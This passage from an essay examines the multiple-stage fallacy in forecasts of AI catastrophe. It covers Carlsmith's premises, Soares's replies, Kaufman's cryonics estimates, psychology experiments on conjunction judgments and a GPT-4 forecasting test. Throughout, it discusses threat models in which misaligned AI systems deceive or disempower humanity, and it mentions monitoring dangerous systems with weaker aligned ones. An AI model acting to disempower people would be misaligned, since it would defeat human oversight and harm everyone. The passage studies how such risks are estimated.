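An analyst who doesn't know which kind of world we live in should give any one step, considered alone, a probability of 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 30% = 48%. Multiplying five of these gives 2.5%, but the true probability is 0.3 × 0.9⁵ + 0.7 × 0.3⁵ = 17.9%, seven times as high. The table shows where the difference comes from.

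| Step | Chance that the world is favourable, given the earlier steps | Chance of this step, given the earlier steps | Chance of all steps so far | The same, using 48% every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 48% | 48% | 48% |
| 2 | 56% | 64% | 31% | 23% |
| 3 | 79% | 78% | 24% | 11% |
| 4 | 92% | 85% | 20% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 97% | 88% | 18% | 2.5% |

By the fourth step, the analyst should be 92% sure of being in the favourable world and should expect the remaining steps to turn out as the earlier ones did.

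An analyst can know all this and still get the answer wrong. Yudkowsky argues that people change their minds less when they imagine a surprise than when they live through one. Suppose the analyst moves each later probability only halfway from 48% to the correct figure. The result is 7.7%, which is closer than 2.5% but still less than half the correct answer. Yudkowsky guesses that Silver made a similar mistake by picturing the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates in the spring, rather than a Trump who had already beaten most of the field.

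The same dispute came up when a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The reviewer listed five things that could prevent a catastrophe from misaligned AI:

- Nobody builds superintelligent agents (10%).
- Ordinary training is enough to align them (70%).
- Better alignment methods succeed where ordinary training failed (70%).
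- A near miss leads people to shut the systems down (60%).
- The systems turn out to be unable to defeat humanity (20%).

The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. The reviewer denied committing the multiple-stage fallacy, because each probability was already conditional on the earlier safeguards having failed.

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that labelling the numbers conditional is not enough. The reviewer was optimistic about better methods partly because developers can shape a system's drives through reinforcement learning, or training with rewards. But the third item assumes that ordinary training of this kind has already failed, so the reviewer had counted the same evidence twice. Harms also objected to the reviewer's idea of taking "the outside view" on each step, which means making a general estimate that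 ignores the details of the case. Someone could give humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, because that feels about right for a year they know nothing about, and would then get a 63% chance of extinction over the century.

Harms's objection about double counting seems to me a correct criticism of the reasoning, but accepting it does not make the total large. Suppose the failure of ordinary training lowers the chance that better methods work from 70% to 50%, and the failure of both lowers the chance of a timely shutdown from 60% to 40%. The total then rises from 2.6% to 6.5%.

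### Early stages as evidence for the person who named them

Sometimes the shared cause is that the theory behind the predicted stages is right. In his *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares argues that the future usually surprises people, so if it passes through the first one or two stages that someone named in advance, the thinking behind the list was probably at least partly right. The later stages then deserve more confidence.

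Some invented numbers illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose a theory has a 10% chance of being right. Each stage it predicts has a 95% chance of happening if the theory is right and a 50% chance if it is wrong. The first stage then has a 54.5% chance of happening. After three stages have happened, the theory has a 43% chance of being right, and the fourth stage has a 69% chance of happening.

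Carlsmith agreed with this in his reply. He suggested three things that might link his premises: Yudkowsky being right in general, AI capabilities growing very fast, and civilisation being generally incompetent. He saw little reason for a direct link between how hard alignment is and how soon advanced AI arrives, and thought the best candidate for linking such facts was one person's theory being right about both.

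*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that multiplying the probabilities of stages gives systematically low answers. The main reason it gives is that sceptics tend to keep their estimates for later stages too close to their old ones. People usually estimate a risk because someone else has predicted it, so each stage that comes true supports that person's view of the world. But a sceptic can learn that this view predicts well without learning how to reason from it.

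But a stage that comes true favours one forecaster over another only if they gave it different probabilities. If the superforecasters' medians are treated as one person's view, they gave Carlsmith's first three premises together a 42% chance, against his 21%. If all three came true, that would favour the superforecasters by a factor of two. If the fourth premise, a trillion-dollar disaster, also came true, the four together would favour Carlsmith only slightly, because the two sides gave them nearly the same joint probability.

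### Missing routes

Yudkowsky did not think overlooked alternatives mattered much in Silver's forecast, though he had often seen them matter elsewhere. They do affect Carlsmith's estimate, which Carlsmith accepts is a lower bound. Soares thought the true risk was higher than the 77% he got by multiplying his probabilities for the premises, partly because a catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false.

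Carlsmith replied that he doubted such scenarios made up close to half of the risk. If he is right, including them would less than double his 5% estimate. By comparison, the shared cause in the five-step example made a sevenfold difference. Engineers have diagrams for finding missing routes, but these won't make an analyst update far enough when imagining that something surprising has happened.

### Middling numbers

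Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about every step will give each one about 50%. Soares points out that the answer for n steps is then about 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. Six steps give about 1.6%, and three give 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these figures, close to their geometric mean of 4.4%. Soares worried that the number of steps had mostly determined Carlsmith's result.

The match is weak evidence. Carlsmith's three-premise version also came to about 5%, whereas three answers of 50% would have given 12.5%. But he was trying to keep the two versions consistent, so this doesn't show that he avoided middling numbers. Middling numbers can't explain the superforecasters' total or Thorstad's, because both are below the 1.6% or so that six answers of 50% would have given.

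The error is worse when the outcome is likely. Suppose a claim is 90% likely, and someone restates it as 24 smaller claims that must all be true. If they give each part 95%, which sounds confident, the product is only 29%. To reach 90%, the parts would need to average 99.6%.

| Number of parts | Average probability each part needs for a total of 90% | Total if each part gets 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.9% | 90% |
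| 6 | 98.3% | 74% |
| 24 | 99.6% | 29% |

Few people are comfortable giving a probability as high as 99.6%. Yudkowsky thinks that people who have read a lot about overconfidence are especially at risk, because they have learned to distrust even 90%. Commenters on his post disagreed about whether the problem is too much confidence or too little. It can be both, since too little confidence in each part produces too much confidence that the whole event won't happen. The same arithmetic can make survival look unlikely if someone lists enough things that must go right. Psychologists have tested how splitting an event into parts changes people's estimates.

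Soares suggests that the conditional probabilities should become so extreme that splitting the claim further would not lower the overall probability. When he tested himself, his probabilities for Carlsmith's three-premise version multiplied to 77%, and his quick estimates for the six-premise version multiplied to 69%. He concluded that he had probably not corrected enough for the fallacy either.

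### Kaufman's defence of the cryonics estimate

Yudkowsky's other example, which he called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious", was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work. Cryonics is the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. In *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities* (2011), Kaufman listed about thirty ways it could fail, from paperwork mistakes to the collapse of society, and gave each a probability.

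Kaufman replied to each charge in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). His probabilities were conditional, as a footnote in the original post had explained. For example, his estimate of the chance that his cryonics company would go out of business assumed that society had not collapsed first. He had left out other routes to revival because he saw only one that mattered, in which people scan the frozen brain and run it as a computer simulation. He put physical revival below 0.1% because the chemicals that protect the tissue during freezing are too toxic. He also denied wanting a low answer. Before building the model, he had decided to sign up if the chance was at least 1 in 33, and he had hoped it would be.

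Kaufman conceded that the first version of his list had so many "other" categories that together they gave a 75% chance of failure, which he later corrected. He also agreed that it is very hard to imagine several surprising steps and fully absorb what they would mean, and said this was a reason to take such predictions less seriously. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post gave the example that, by Kaufman's numbers, a person had only about a 3% chance of being frozen properly and staying frozen. If that happened, the commenter argued, a likely explanation would be that cryonics had become big and successful, which would make most of the later failures less likely.

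The best evidence for Kaufman's side is an exercise he ran on a bus, described in *More Cryonics Probability Estimates* (2012). Six people, including Kaufman, went through a revised list of 24 possible failures, each settling on an answer before anyone shared theirs. Their final estimates ranged from a 65% chance of success to 1 in 1,500. The most optimistic person gave each step, on average, about a 98% chance of going right, so a list of 24 steps does not force people to a low answer.

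Kaufman's own estimate was the lowest, and he differed most from the others on one question. He gave a 95% chance that current freezing methods fail to preserve everything that matters, while the others gave between 0% and 60%. He had raised his figure after reading a neuroscientist's argument that freezing destroys information about the connections between brain cells. With 0% on that question, his total would have been 1 in 75, still lower than anyone else's. But a large part of his pessimism came from a specific claim that others could check and dispute.

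In the comments on *More Cryonics Probability Estimates*, Yudkowsky objected to the revised list. He argued that dividing failure into ever smaller categories raises the total probability people assign to it, and that he could make success look almost certain by dividing up the routes to success instead. Another commenter replied that breaking down both success and failure would be better than breaking down neither.

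### The name and the track record

Several commenters objected to the word "fallacy" because it leaves unclear whether the mistake is breaking an event into stages at all or making the specific errors that Yudkowsky describes. The chain rule is exact, so the method can't be invalid in itself. The commenters also thought the name made it too easy to dismiss an estimate for using stages, without showing which number was wrong. They felt that Yudkowsky had dismissed Kaufman's estimate this way.

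Kaufman asked for more examples before anyone decided whether the method helps or hurts, since Yudkowsky had offered only two. He pointed out that businesses often use it to predict how many people will complete a series of steps, such as visiting a website, signing up and paying. He said these predictions do much better than guessing the final figure directly. But a business can measure how many people complete each step and compare its prediction with the result, which nobody can do for cryonics or an AI takeover.

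Good forecasters also reportedly use the method. One commenter quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, who recalled it as something "the top forecasters would use all the time" and did not remember anyone finding it inaccurate. *Multiple stages of fallacy* describes it as the default method of very good forecasters, even though the post argues that the method's answers are too low. Its author had not seen good evidence that this happens in practice. These are impressions, and the tournament questions mostly had short deadlines, so forecasters could learn from their mistakes.

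When people give both kinds of estimate, the direct one is sometimes much higher, as it was for Kokotajlo and for Bates's respondents. We would expect this if Yudkowsky is right, but it doesn't show which estimate is more accurate, because people who estimate an outcome directly may forget how many things have to happen.

### Carlsmith's "true conjunctiveness"

Carlsmith replied to Soares that some outcomes do require many separate things to happen. His example was a prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. The right way to estimate how likely this is is to break it into parts and multiply their probabilities. In his view, every argument has a degree of "true conjunctiveness", and a good breakdown should reflect that degree without adding to it.

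He also proposed dealing with shared causes by making them premises. If Trump's chances depended mainly on whether he was a really effective campaigner, a forecaster should estimate that directly, and then add the chance that he wins without being one. In the five-step example, the favourable world has a 30% chance, and five steps at 90% each have a 59% chance of all happening within it. Multiplying gives 17.7%, almost exactly the true answer of 17.9%. The remaining 0.2 percentage points come from the unfavourable world. This version is far more accurate even though it has six factors instead of five, so the length of a list is a poor guide to whether it is misleading.

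Carlsmith thought the argument about AI needed at least two stages and probably three: advanced AI arrives, alignment is a real problem, and people fail to solve it and die. He thought a reasonable person could be unsure about each for different reasons. He conceded that a trillion-dollar disaster and full disempowerment might be more closely linked than he had allowed for in his numbers, and said he was considering revising his fifth premise. Soares accepted that some arguments are conjunctive by nature, but thought Carlsmith's numbers were far too low.

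Carlsmith describes finding the right breakdown as a matter of "discriminating taste", which is a difficulty for this reply. Two people with different tastes could defend different lists and accuse each other of adding or hiding steps.

### Telling a sound use from a faulty one

Some checks depend less on taste. For example, an analyst can assume the earlier stages have happened and multiply only the probabilities of the later ones. For Silver, this gives 25% after four stages. For the superforecasters, it gives a 2% chance of existential catastrophe after misaligned AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage. A forecaster can then imagine reading news of that damage and ask whether they would really say 2%. If they would say 20%, their overall estimate should be about 2% instead of 0.2%.

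Merging neighbouring steps is another useful check. Bentham's Bulldog gave ordinary training a 70% chance of working, and better methods a 70% chance if it didn't. Harms pointed out that together these imply a 91% chance that one or the other works. Merging the steps doesn't change the overall estimate, but someone comfortable with each 70% may hesitate to defend 91%. If so, at least one of the original numbers needs to change.

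It also helps to check which numbers make the total low. Kaufman's total depended heavily on one pessimistic answer that had a stated reason. Silver gave each of six stages a 50% chance, so his total was 1 in 64. When an analyst has no particular reason for any of the numbers, adding or removing a stage changes the total without adding any information.

To account for causes that several steps share, the analyst can write down the most likely explanation for the earlier steps before estimating each later one. If the same explanation keeps appearing, the analyst should make it a premise, as Nanda suggested for warning shots. The analyst should also note the evidence behind each number and remove any evidence already assumed to be wrong at an earlier step.

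## Experiments on judging an event in parts

Yudkowsky and Kaufman disagreed partly over whether people judge an event better as a whole or step by step. Psychologists have run experiments on this since at least the early 1970s. Most of these experiments test whether people's answers are consistent with each other. Fewer test whether splitting a question makes the answer more accurate, and those mostly use questions about quantities, such as the number of car accidents in a year.

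### Judging a conjunction as a whole

People tend to overestimate the chance that several events will all happen. In *On the subjective probability of compound events*, Bar-Hillel (1973) asked people to choose between a gamble on one simple event and a gamble on a series of such events. Their choices suggested that they judged the probability of the series to be too close to the probabilities of its components. They overestimated the probability of conjunctions, where every event has to happen, and underestimated the probability of disjunctions, where one is enough.

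If a plan needs ten independent steps to succeed, and each has a 95% chance, the plan has about a 60% chance of working. Someone who starts from 95% and adjusts too little might say 80%. A system with ten independent weak points, each with a 5% chance of failing, has about a 40% chance of at least one failure, but the same person might start from 5% and say 20%. The first error, overrating a conjunction, makes a long attack look too likely to succeed. The second, underrating a disjunction, makes a defence with many weak points look too strong.

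Many people also break a more basic rule, that a conjunction can't be more probable than any of its parts. When researchers asked about events with three independent parts, fewer than half of the respondents followed this rule consistently. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call the error the conjunction fallacy. Their best-known problem describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about social justice as a student. Most people judged "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" more probable than "Linda is a bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

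| Question | Respondents | Committed the fallacy |
|---|---|---|
| Linda: which of two statements is more probable? | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Linda: a bank teller "whether or not" she is a feminist | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Linda: which statement would you bet on? | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Linda: rate the probability of each statement | 64 graduate students with statistics courses | 36% |
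| Which symptoms will a patient have? | 103 physicians | 91% on average |

Training in statistics helped when the comparison was easy to see, as in the fourth row. But when the two statements about Linda were in a list of eight, 85% of a group of doctoral students in decision science still ranked them in the wrong order.

Tversky and Kahneman's experiment on forecasts is the closest to a threat model. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

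Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together, and that their answer to the easier question raises their answer to the harder one. Multiplying separate estimates prevents this mistake. A forecaster who gives the invasion a 1% chance, and a suspension after an invasion a 30% chance, gets 0.3% for both, and can't get more than 1% however convincing the story is. Tversky and Kahneman also warn in the same article that a detailed scenario of causally linked events may seem more probable than a subset of those events. This is the best experimental argument for multiplying the probabilities of separate steps.

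But inconsistent answers don't show which answer is wrong. The analysts who were asked only about a suspension of relations may have given too low a number because they hadn't thought of an invasion of Poland. In that case the more detailed question produced the better estimate, and the lesson would be to look for overlooked ways the event could happen.

### What causes the fallacy

Tversky and Kahneman explain the Linda problem by saying that people judge how well a description fits her, and "feminist bank teller" fits better than "bank teller". One objection is that "probability" has several everyday meanings, so people may have been answering a different question than the researchers meant. Sides, Osherson and colleagues (2002) tested this in *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy* by having people bet on unambiguously worded statements, and the fallacy was just as frequent.

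Other results count against the idea that people judge by fit. *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* (Costello and Watts, 2016) describes an experiment by Gavanski and Roskos-Ewoldsen in which people judged the eyes and hair colour of aliens on imaginary planets. People had no stereotype to compare the aliens with, yet they committed the conjunction fallacy as often as in problems like Linda's. Fallacy rates also range from about 10% for some pairs of events to 85% for others.

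Costello and Watts propose that people reason correctly but with random noise. In the basic version of their model, a person samples memories, counts those that contain the event, and misreads each one with probability d. The average estimate of an event with true probability p is then

(1 − 2d) × p + d

which pulls every estimate towards 50%. This makes small probabilities too large and large ones too small. The table applies the formula to an event that needs six independent steps, with an error rate of 10% for the steps and for the event as a whole.

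| True chance of each step | True chance of all six | Multiplying six noisy estimates | One noisy estimate of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 11% |
| 80% | 26% | 16% | 31% |
| 95% | 74% | 40% | 69% |

If each step is as uncertain as a coin toss, multiplying gives the right answer and the direct estimate is seven times too high. If each step is nearly certain, the direct estimate is much better. So if this model is right, splitting an event into steps will tend to improve estimates when the event is improbable and the steps are uncertain, and worsen them when the event is probable and the steps are nearly certain. This is hard to apply to AI takeover because the two sides disagree about which kind of event it is.

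### Naming the alternatives

Splitting an event into alternatives tends to raise people's estimates of its probability. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different numbers. People generally give a higher probability to "a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" than to "an accident". They call listing the alternatives in this way unpacking. It can remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, or make them pay more attention to ones they already had in mind.

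In the theory, each description has some amount of support, s, which stands for how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Unpacking A raises s(A) and therefore the probability of A. Unpacking B lowers the probability of A.

*Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) tested this on 59 hospital doctors, who read about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half were given a longer list, which named three more diagnoses before "none of the above". Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" a probability of 50%, while those with the long list gave the same possibilities a total of 69%. The average estimate for gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

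An experiment with 52 physicians in Tel Aviv shows that unpacking an event can go too far. Each physician estimated the probability of one of four possible outcomes for a heart-attack patient.

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

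Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so the estimates should add up to 100%. Every group's estimate was also higher than the frequency reported in the medical literature. If four teams each studied one route to an AI catastrophe, adding their estimates could overstate the risk in the same way.

When only two outcomes were possible, the answers were consistent. On average, medical students gave a 78% chance of surviving the hospital stay and a 21% chance of dying during it, which add to 99%. So people underrate possibilities that nobody has named, rather than simply overrating whatever a question asks about. But naming parts doesn't always raise an estimate. In later experiments, naming only unlikely parts lowered it.

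Support theory is about alternatives, but it also suggests why a list of required steps could lower an estimate. The outcome fails if any required step fails, so listing the steps unpacks the outcome's failure. Suppose an analyst sees 30 units of support for a catastrophe and 30 for its absence, and that each route to catastrophe or way of avoiding it gets 15 units once the analyst names it.

| What the analyst lists | Support for catastrophe | Support for no catastrophe | Judged probability of catastrophe |
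|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| Three routes to catastrophe | 45 | 30 | 60% |
| Four required steps, so four ways to avoid it | 30 | 60 | 33% |
| Both lists | 45 | 60 | 43% |

These numbers are invented, and the experiments with doctors used named alternatives rather than required steps. But the example matches Yudkowsky's complaint about Kaufman's cryonics list. It also shows that how an event is split can raise or lower an estimate without any new evidence.

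The theory doesn't identify the most accurate description. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail. In a threat model, this would mean describing the routes to catastrophe in as much detail as the ways of avoiding it.

### Accuracy tests with quantities

To test accuracy, researchers need questions whose answers they can look up. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) gave 151 students up to five questions about quantities in the United States. About half of the students estimated each quantity directly, and the rest estimated its parts. One question was how many postcards high-school students in Philadelphia had sent in for a radio contest. The parts were the area's population, the share of people in high school, the share of those students who took part, and the average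 number of cards each participant sent.

The researchers measured error by dividing the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller, so a perfect answer scores 1. The table shows the median errors for 50 students who competed for small cash prizes.

| Quantity | Direct estimate | Estimate from parts |
|---|---|---|
| Families | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| High-school dropouts | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| Packs of Polaroid colour film | 10.2 | 7.0 |
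| Pounds of tobacco | 18.0 | 7.4 |
| Contest postcards | 831 | 148 |

Splitting helped most on the questions students knew least about. Across all the classes, it did worse than direct estimation in only one of 13 comparisons and significantly better in nine. The estimates could still be very poor, as they were for the postcards. The researchers had written the lists of parts for the students. When 11 other students wrote their own lists for two of the problems, they did worse than 11 who received ready-made ones, though the difference was not statistically significant.

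A larger experiment found that splitting can also do harm. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, collected 1,078 estimates of ten quantities from 280 people. They expected splitting to help only when the quantity was very large and people were very unsure of it. It reduced the average error for five of the six large quantities and increased it for three of the four small ones. These are some of the clearest cases, using the same measure of error:

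| Quantity | Direct estimate | Estimate from parts |
|---|---|---|
| US car accidents per year | 93 | 1.9 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 34 | 1.7 |
| World wheat production in bushels | 46 | 6.9 |
| US bank failures in 1993 | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 47 |

Splitting worked badly for the question about immigrants because the parts were no easier to estimate than the total. People disagreed about each part as much as about the total, and their errors on the parts were not independent.

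Errors in the same direction build up quickly. As MacGregor and Armstrong note, two parts that are each 20% too high make the product 44% too high. If six parts are each off by a factor of 1.2 in random directions, the product is typically off by a factor of about 1.6, or about 3 if all six errors go the same way. Splitting is worthwhile only if a direct estimate would be off by more than the product.

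Carlsmith's premises pass one version of this test. Nine reviewers gave a figure for every premise. Excluding Thorstad, whose answers were extreme, the products of each reviewer's figures differ by a factor of about 107, but the figures for any single premise differ by a factor of 9 at most. Unlike in the question about immigrants, people disagreed less about each part than about the whole. But the reviewers had all seen Carlsmith's own numbers, and people can agree on a number that is wrong.

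MacGregor and Armstrong suggest that very small numbers might also count as extreme, such as the chance of dying from botulism next year, which they give as 1 in 100 million. If so, splitting might help someone who has no feel for the difference between 0.1% and 0.001%. Their experiment did not test this, because all its extreme numbers were large.

### Forecasting events that happen once

Splitting an estimate of wheat production into parts differs from splitting an estimate of the chance of an AI takeover. People know roughly how many people live in the world and how much bread they eat, and they can estimate each number without first imagining that something surprising is true. For an event that happens once, the parts are conditional probabilities, and the later ones may describe a world that nobody has seen. Researchers also need many such forecasts to measure accuracy, because a single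 outcome provides little evidence.

*The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* gives a formula for the random error in a probability estimated in parts, based on the characteristics of the estimates for those parts, and compares it with the error in a direct estimate. The formula can show when splitting makes answers more consistent, but it can't detect a bias that affects every answer, such as conditioning too little on earlier steps.

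Controlled comparisons of split and direct forecasts are rare. A 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, quoted by the blogger niplav (2024), found only a few. In one, forecasters did better when they estimated the trend, the seasonal pattern and the random part of a series of figures separately, though they were forecasting a quantity rather than an event. The review also cites a warning from Goodwin and Wright that splitting may reduce accuracy when the parts are more complex or less familiar than the whole, or when forecasters tire of answering so many questions. Carlsmith's fifth premise, about what follows a trillion-dollar AI disaster, seems to be one such unfamiliar part.

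Forecasting tournaments do score predictions of single events, and some of the best forecasters reportedly split their questions, but that doesn't show that splitting made them good. In the comments on niplav's earlier post, *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, one reader pointed out that splitting is among the standard rules for superforecasters, then looked for a randomised trial of those rules and apparently found none. Another commenter thought sports betting supports the method, because the natural way to estimate a team's chance of winning the World Cup is to estimate its chance in each match. But bookmakers, like the businesses in Kaufman's example, can check their estimates against results.

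A third commenter raised a problem with any such comparison. People who have to split a question will usually think about it for longer, so a better forecast may come from the extra effort rather than from the splitting.

The same problem affects niplav's own test. In April 2024, niplav gave OpenAI's GPT-4 language model 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had resolved after the model's training ended. One prompt asked only for a probability. The other asked the model to list necessary and sufficient conditions, estimate the probability of each given the earlier ones, and multiply. On a logarithmic score, where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% gets −0.69, the direct forecasts scored −0.439 and the multiplied ones −0.206.

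This is a large improvement, and it surprised niplav, who had given a 75% chance that the direct forecasts would do better. But the direct prompt had left the model no room to reason. niplav now thinks that multiplying pushes probabilities too close to zero but also makes the forecaster think harder, and that the second effect matters more. niplav gave a 55% chance that just telling the model to think step by step would beat multiplication. Newer models usually reason before they answer, so they may gain less from being told to split a question.

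Lower probabilities could also have improved the score without any better reasoning. If 80% of a set of questions resolve "no", a forecaster who always says 50% averages −0.69, and one who always says 20% averages −0.50, although neither can tell which events will happen. The difference of 0.19 is close to GPT-4's gain of 0.23. If most of the 100 questions resolved "no", a habit of giving low answers could account for much of that gain. The same habit would lower the score on questions about unlikely events that do happen.

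A better experiment would take little time. niplav suggests that four forecasters could make 70 forecasts in under six hours by spending 20 minutes on each and deciding at random whether to split the event into parts. Asking them to write out their reasoning whether or not they split it would help to separate the effect of splitting from the effect of effort. To be relevant to AI threats, the questions would need to include events whose early steps seem unlikely, because Yudkowsky expects people to condition too little on such steps when they estimate the later ones.

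## Which outcome needs many things to happen, catastrophe or survival

Writers on AI risk disagree about which outcome is the default and which needs many things to happen. Some expect humanity to survive unless a series of failures leads to catastrophe, while others expect powerful AI to destroy humanity unless people prevent it through a series of successes.

If survival requires A, B and C, then catastrophe follows if any one of them fails, so "survival is conjunctive" and "catastrophe is disjunctive" are the same claim. Someone who is unsure about every condition and gives each a middling probability will get a low probability for whichever outcome requires all of them. The table shows the resulting probability of catastrophe, assuming the listed conditions are each necessary and jointly sufficient.

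| Conditions | Catastrophe needs all of them | Survival needs all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 at 50% each | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 6 at 50% each | 1.6% | 98.4% |
| 3 at 80% each | 51% | 49% |
| 6 at 80% each | 26% | 74% |

With six coin tosses, the choice of default moves the risk from 1.6% to 98.4% without any evidence about AI.

### Soares's chain for survival

Carlsmith tried to check for this problem by rewording his premises so that each described a way for things to go well, which gave about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares objects that the reworded version has the same structure as the original, because any one of the good developments is still enough for survival. Someone who assigns 50% to every premise therefore gets a survival probability of 7/8 from three premises and 63/64 from six. A real test would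 list conditions that must all hold for survival.

Soares gave an example in which humanity survives to 2070 only if three conditions hold: there are at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and the research culture takes alignment seriously and is competent at it. A person trying to be reasonably uncertain might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares said these were not his own numbers. He wanted to show how pessimistic the method becomes when survival is the outcome that requires many conditions.

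Carlsmith found the example helpful but replied that the three things are not strictly necessary. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a mediocre research community might still solve an easy problem. If survival is certain when all three conditions hold and has a 30% chance when any of them fails, the total probability of survival is 22.5% + 0.775 × 30%, or about 46%, which is about twice the original figure.

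The reply also applies to Carlsmith's own list, though he doubted that his premises missed most of the risk. He thought he and Soares disagreed mainly because he put more weight on hopeful possibilities for many separate variables, including how easy alignment is, how suddenly capabilities grow and how competently society responds. If he is right, rearranging the premises won't resolve their disagreement.

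### Reaching a state that stays safe

In a related criticism, Eli Lifland, the forecaster among Carlsmith's reviewers who put the risk at 30%, argued that people should ask how the world could reach a state where an AI catastrophe is extremely unlikely and stays that way. He compared this to thinking about "win conditions" in a strategy board game, positions from which players would feel fairly sure of winning. One intermediate state might involve the major developers agreeing to slow down while they use weaker, aligned systems to watch for dangerous ones.

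Lifland's main reason was that many developers will be able to build powerful systems. Carlsmith's premises encourage readers to picture one system, or one group of systems, and ask whether it would disempower humanity. But humanity is safe only if nobody deploys such a system. If ten developers each independently have a 95% chance of never deploying one, the chance that none of them does is only 60%. With thirty developers, it is 21%. But if all thirty rely on the same safety method, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the chance could stay close to 95%.

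Carlsmith replied that asking about a good future is too broad, because it brings in people misusing aligned systems, disasters unrelated to AI, and futures that are merely mediocre. Lifland conceded that the breadth would make the project harder, but thought an analyst could ask which states are stable enough to prevent a catastrophe without asking which are best. Carlsmith agreed that his report could have put more emphasis on the need for a state in which nobody deploys a system that disempowers humanity.

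The default may also change partway through a scenario. People survive today without restraining a misaligned superintelligence, but survival might take continuous effort once many developers could build one. Carlsmith's first three premises, which cover whether powerful systems are feasible, attractive and hard to align, multiply to 20.8%. If those hold, his last three give a 24.7% chance of catastrophe, for a total of 5.1%. Suppose an analyst keeps the first half but asks what survival would require, and names three things with an 80% chance each. The chance that at least one fails is 49%, which raises the total risk to 10%.

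### Ruin by many routes

Soares later set out his own view in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), a forum post under the name So8res. He put the chance of ruin from misaligned AI within our lifetimes at over 90%. He thinks humanity would have to hit a small target to survive, whereas people had told him that he seemed to treat catastrophe as the small target.

The post lists about fifteen things that need to go right, in three groups. The state of the world has to allow someone to use AI to prevent disaster, which includes giving a leading developer enough time. Researchers have to solve the technical problem and notice every lethal difficulty early enough to deal with it. The organisation that builds the AI first has to tell real solutions from fake ones, keep its staff together and avoid leaking the technology.

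If all fifteen items were necessary and each had a 90% chance given the earlier ones, survival would have a 21% chance. For survival to have less than a 10% chance, the average for each item would have to be below 86%. Soares does not multiply the chances, though, and he says some items can substitute for others. An excellent technical solution might make good coordination unnecessary. He also allows for routes that avoid the problem, such as scanning and emulating human brains before anyone builds advanced AI.

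He anticipated the objection that he was committing the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. He accepted that the items are correlated, mainly because they depend on humanity's general competence, and that survival is therefore more likely than the product of the separate chances. Adding problems to the list can't push his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. This is a good answer, but it means the fifteen items contribute little to the 90%. Most of it comes from his belief that humanity is unlikely to become much more competent about AI than it seems to be about everything else.

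Soares and Carlsmith had already discussed evidence on that question. Soares called COVID-19 a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, and predicted that governments still would not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong public reaction against nuclear power after Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. He could imagine research bans and countries threatening to bomb each other's computing centres if a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it. Soares agreed that this might prompt such a response. He did not expect such an event, because the AI would have to be capable enough to kill millions but not everyone.

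Commenters on the 2022 post named further ways to survive. One reader, titotal, was concerned that Soares had not listed "an early rogue AI will defeat us" as a premise, although the argument needs it. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied that human intelligence is a low bar. He gave the example of the board game Go, where only a year passed between an AI's first win against a professional and the last time a professional beat the best AI. This is weak evidence at most, as Bensinger recognised, because Go has fixed rules and needs no laboratories or factories. Another reader, RAB, objected that Soares had left out warning shots that lead to a huge effort, slow growth in capabilities, and the possibility that advanced AI is much further away.

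### Putting the burden of proof on survival

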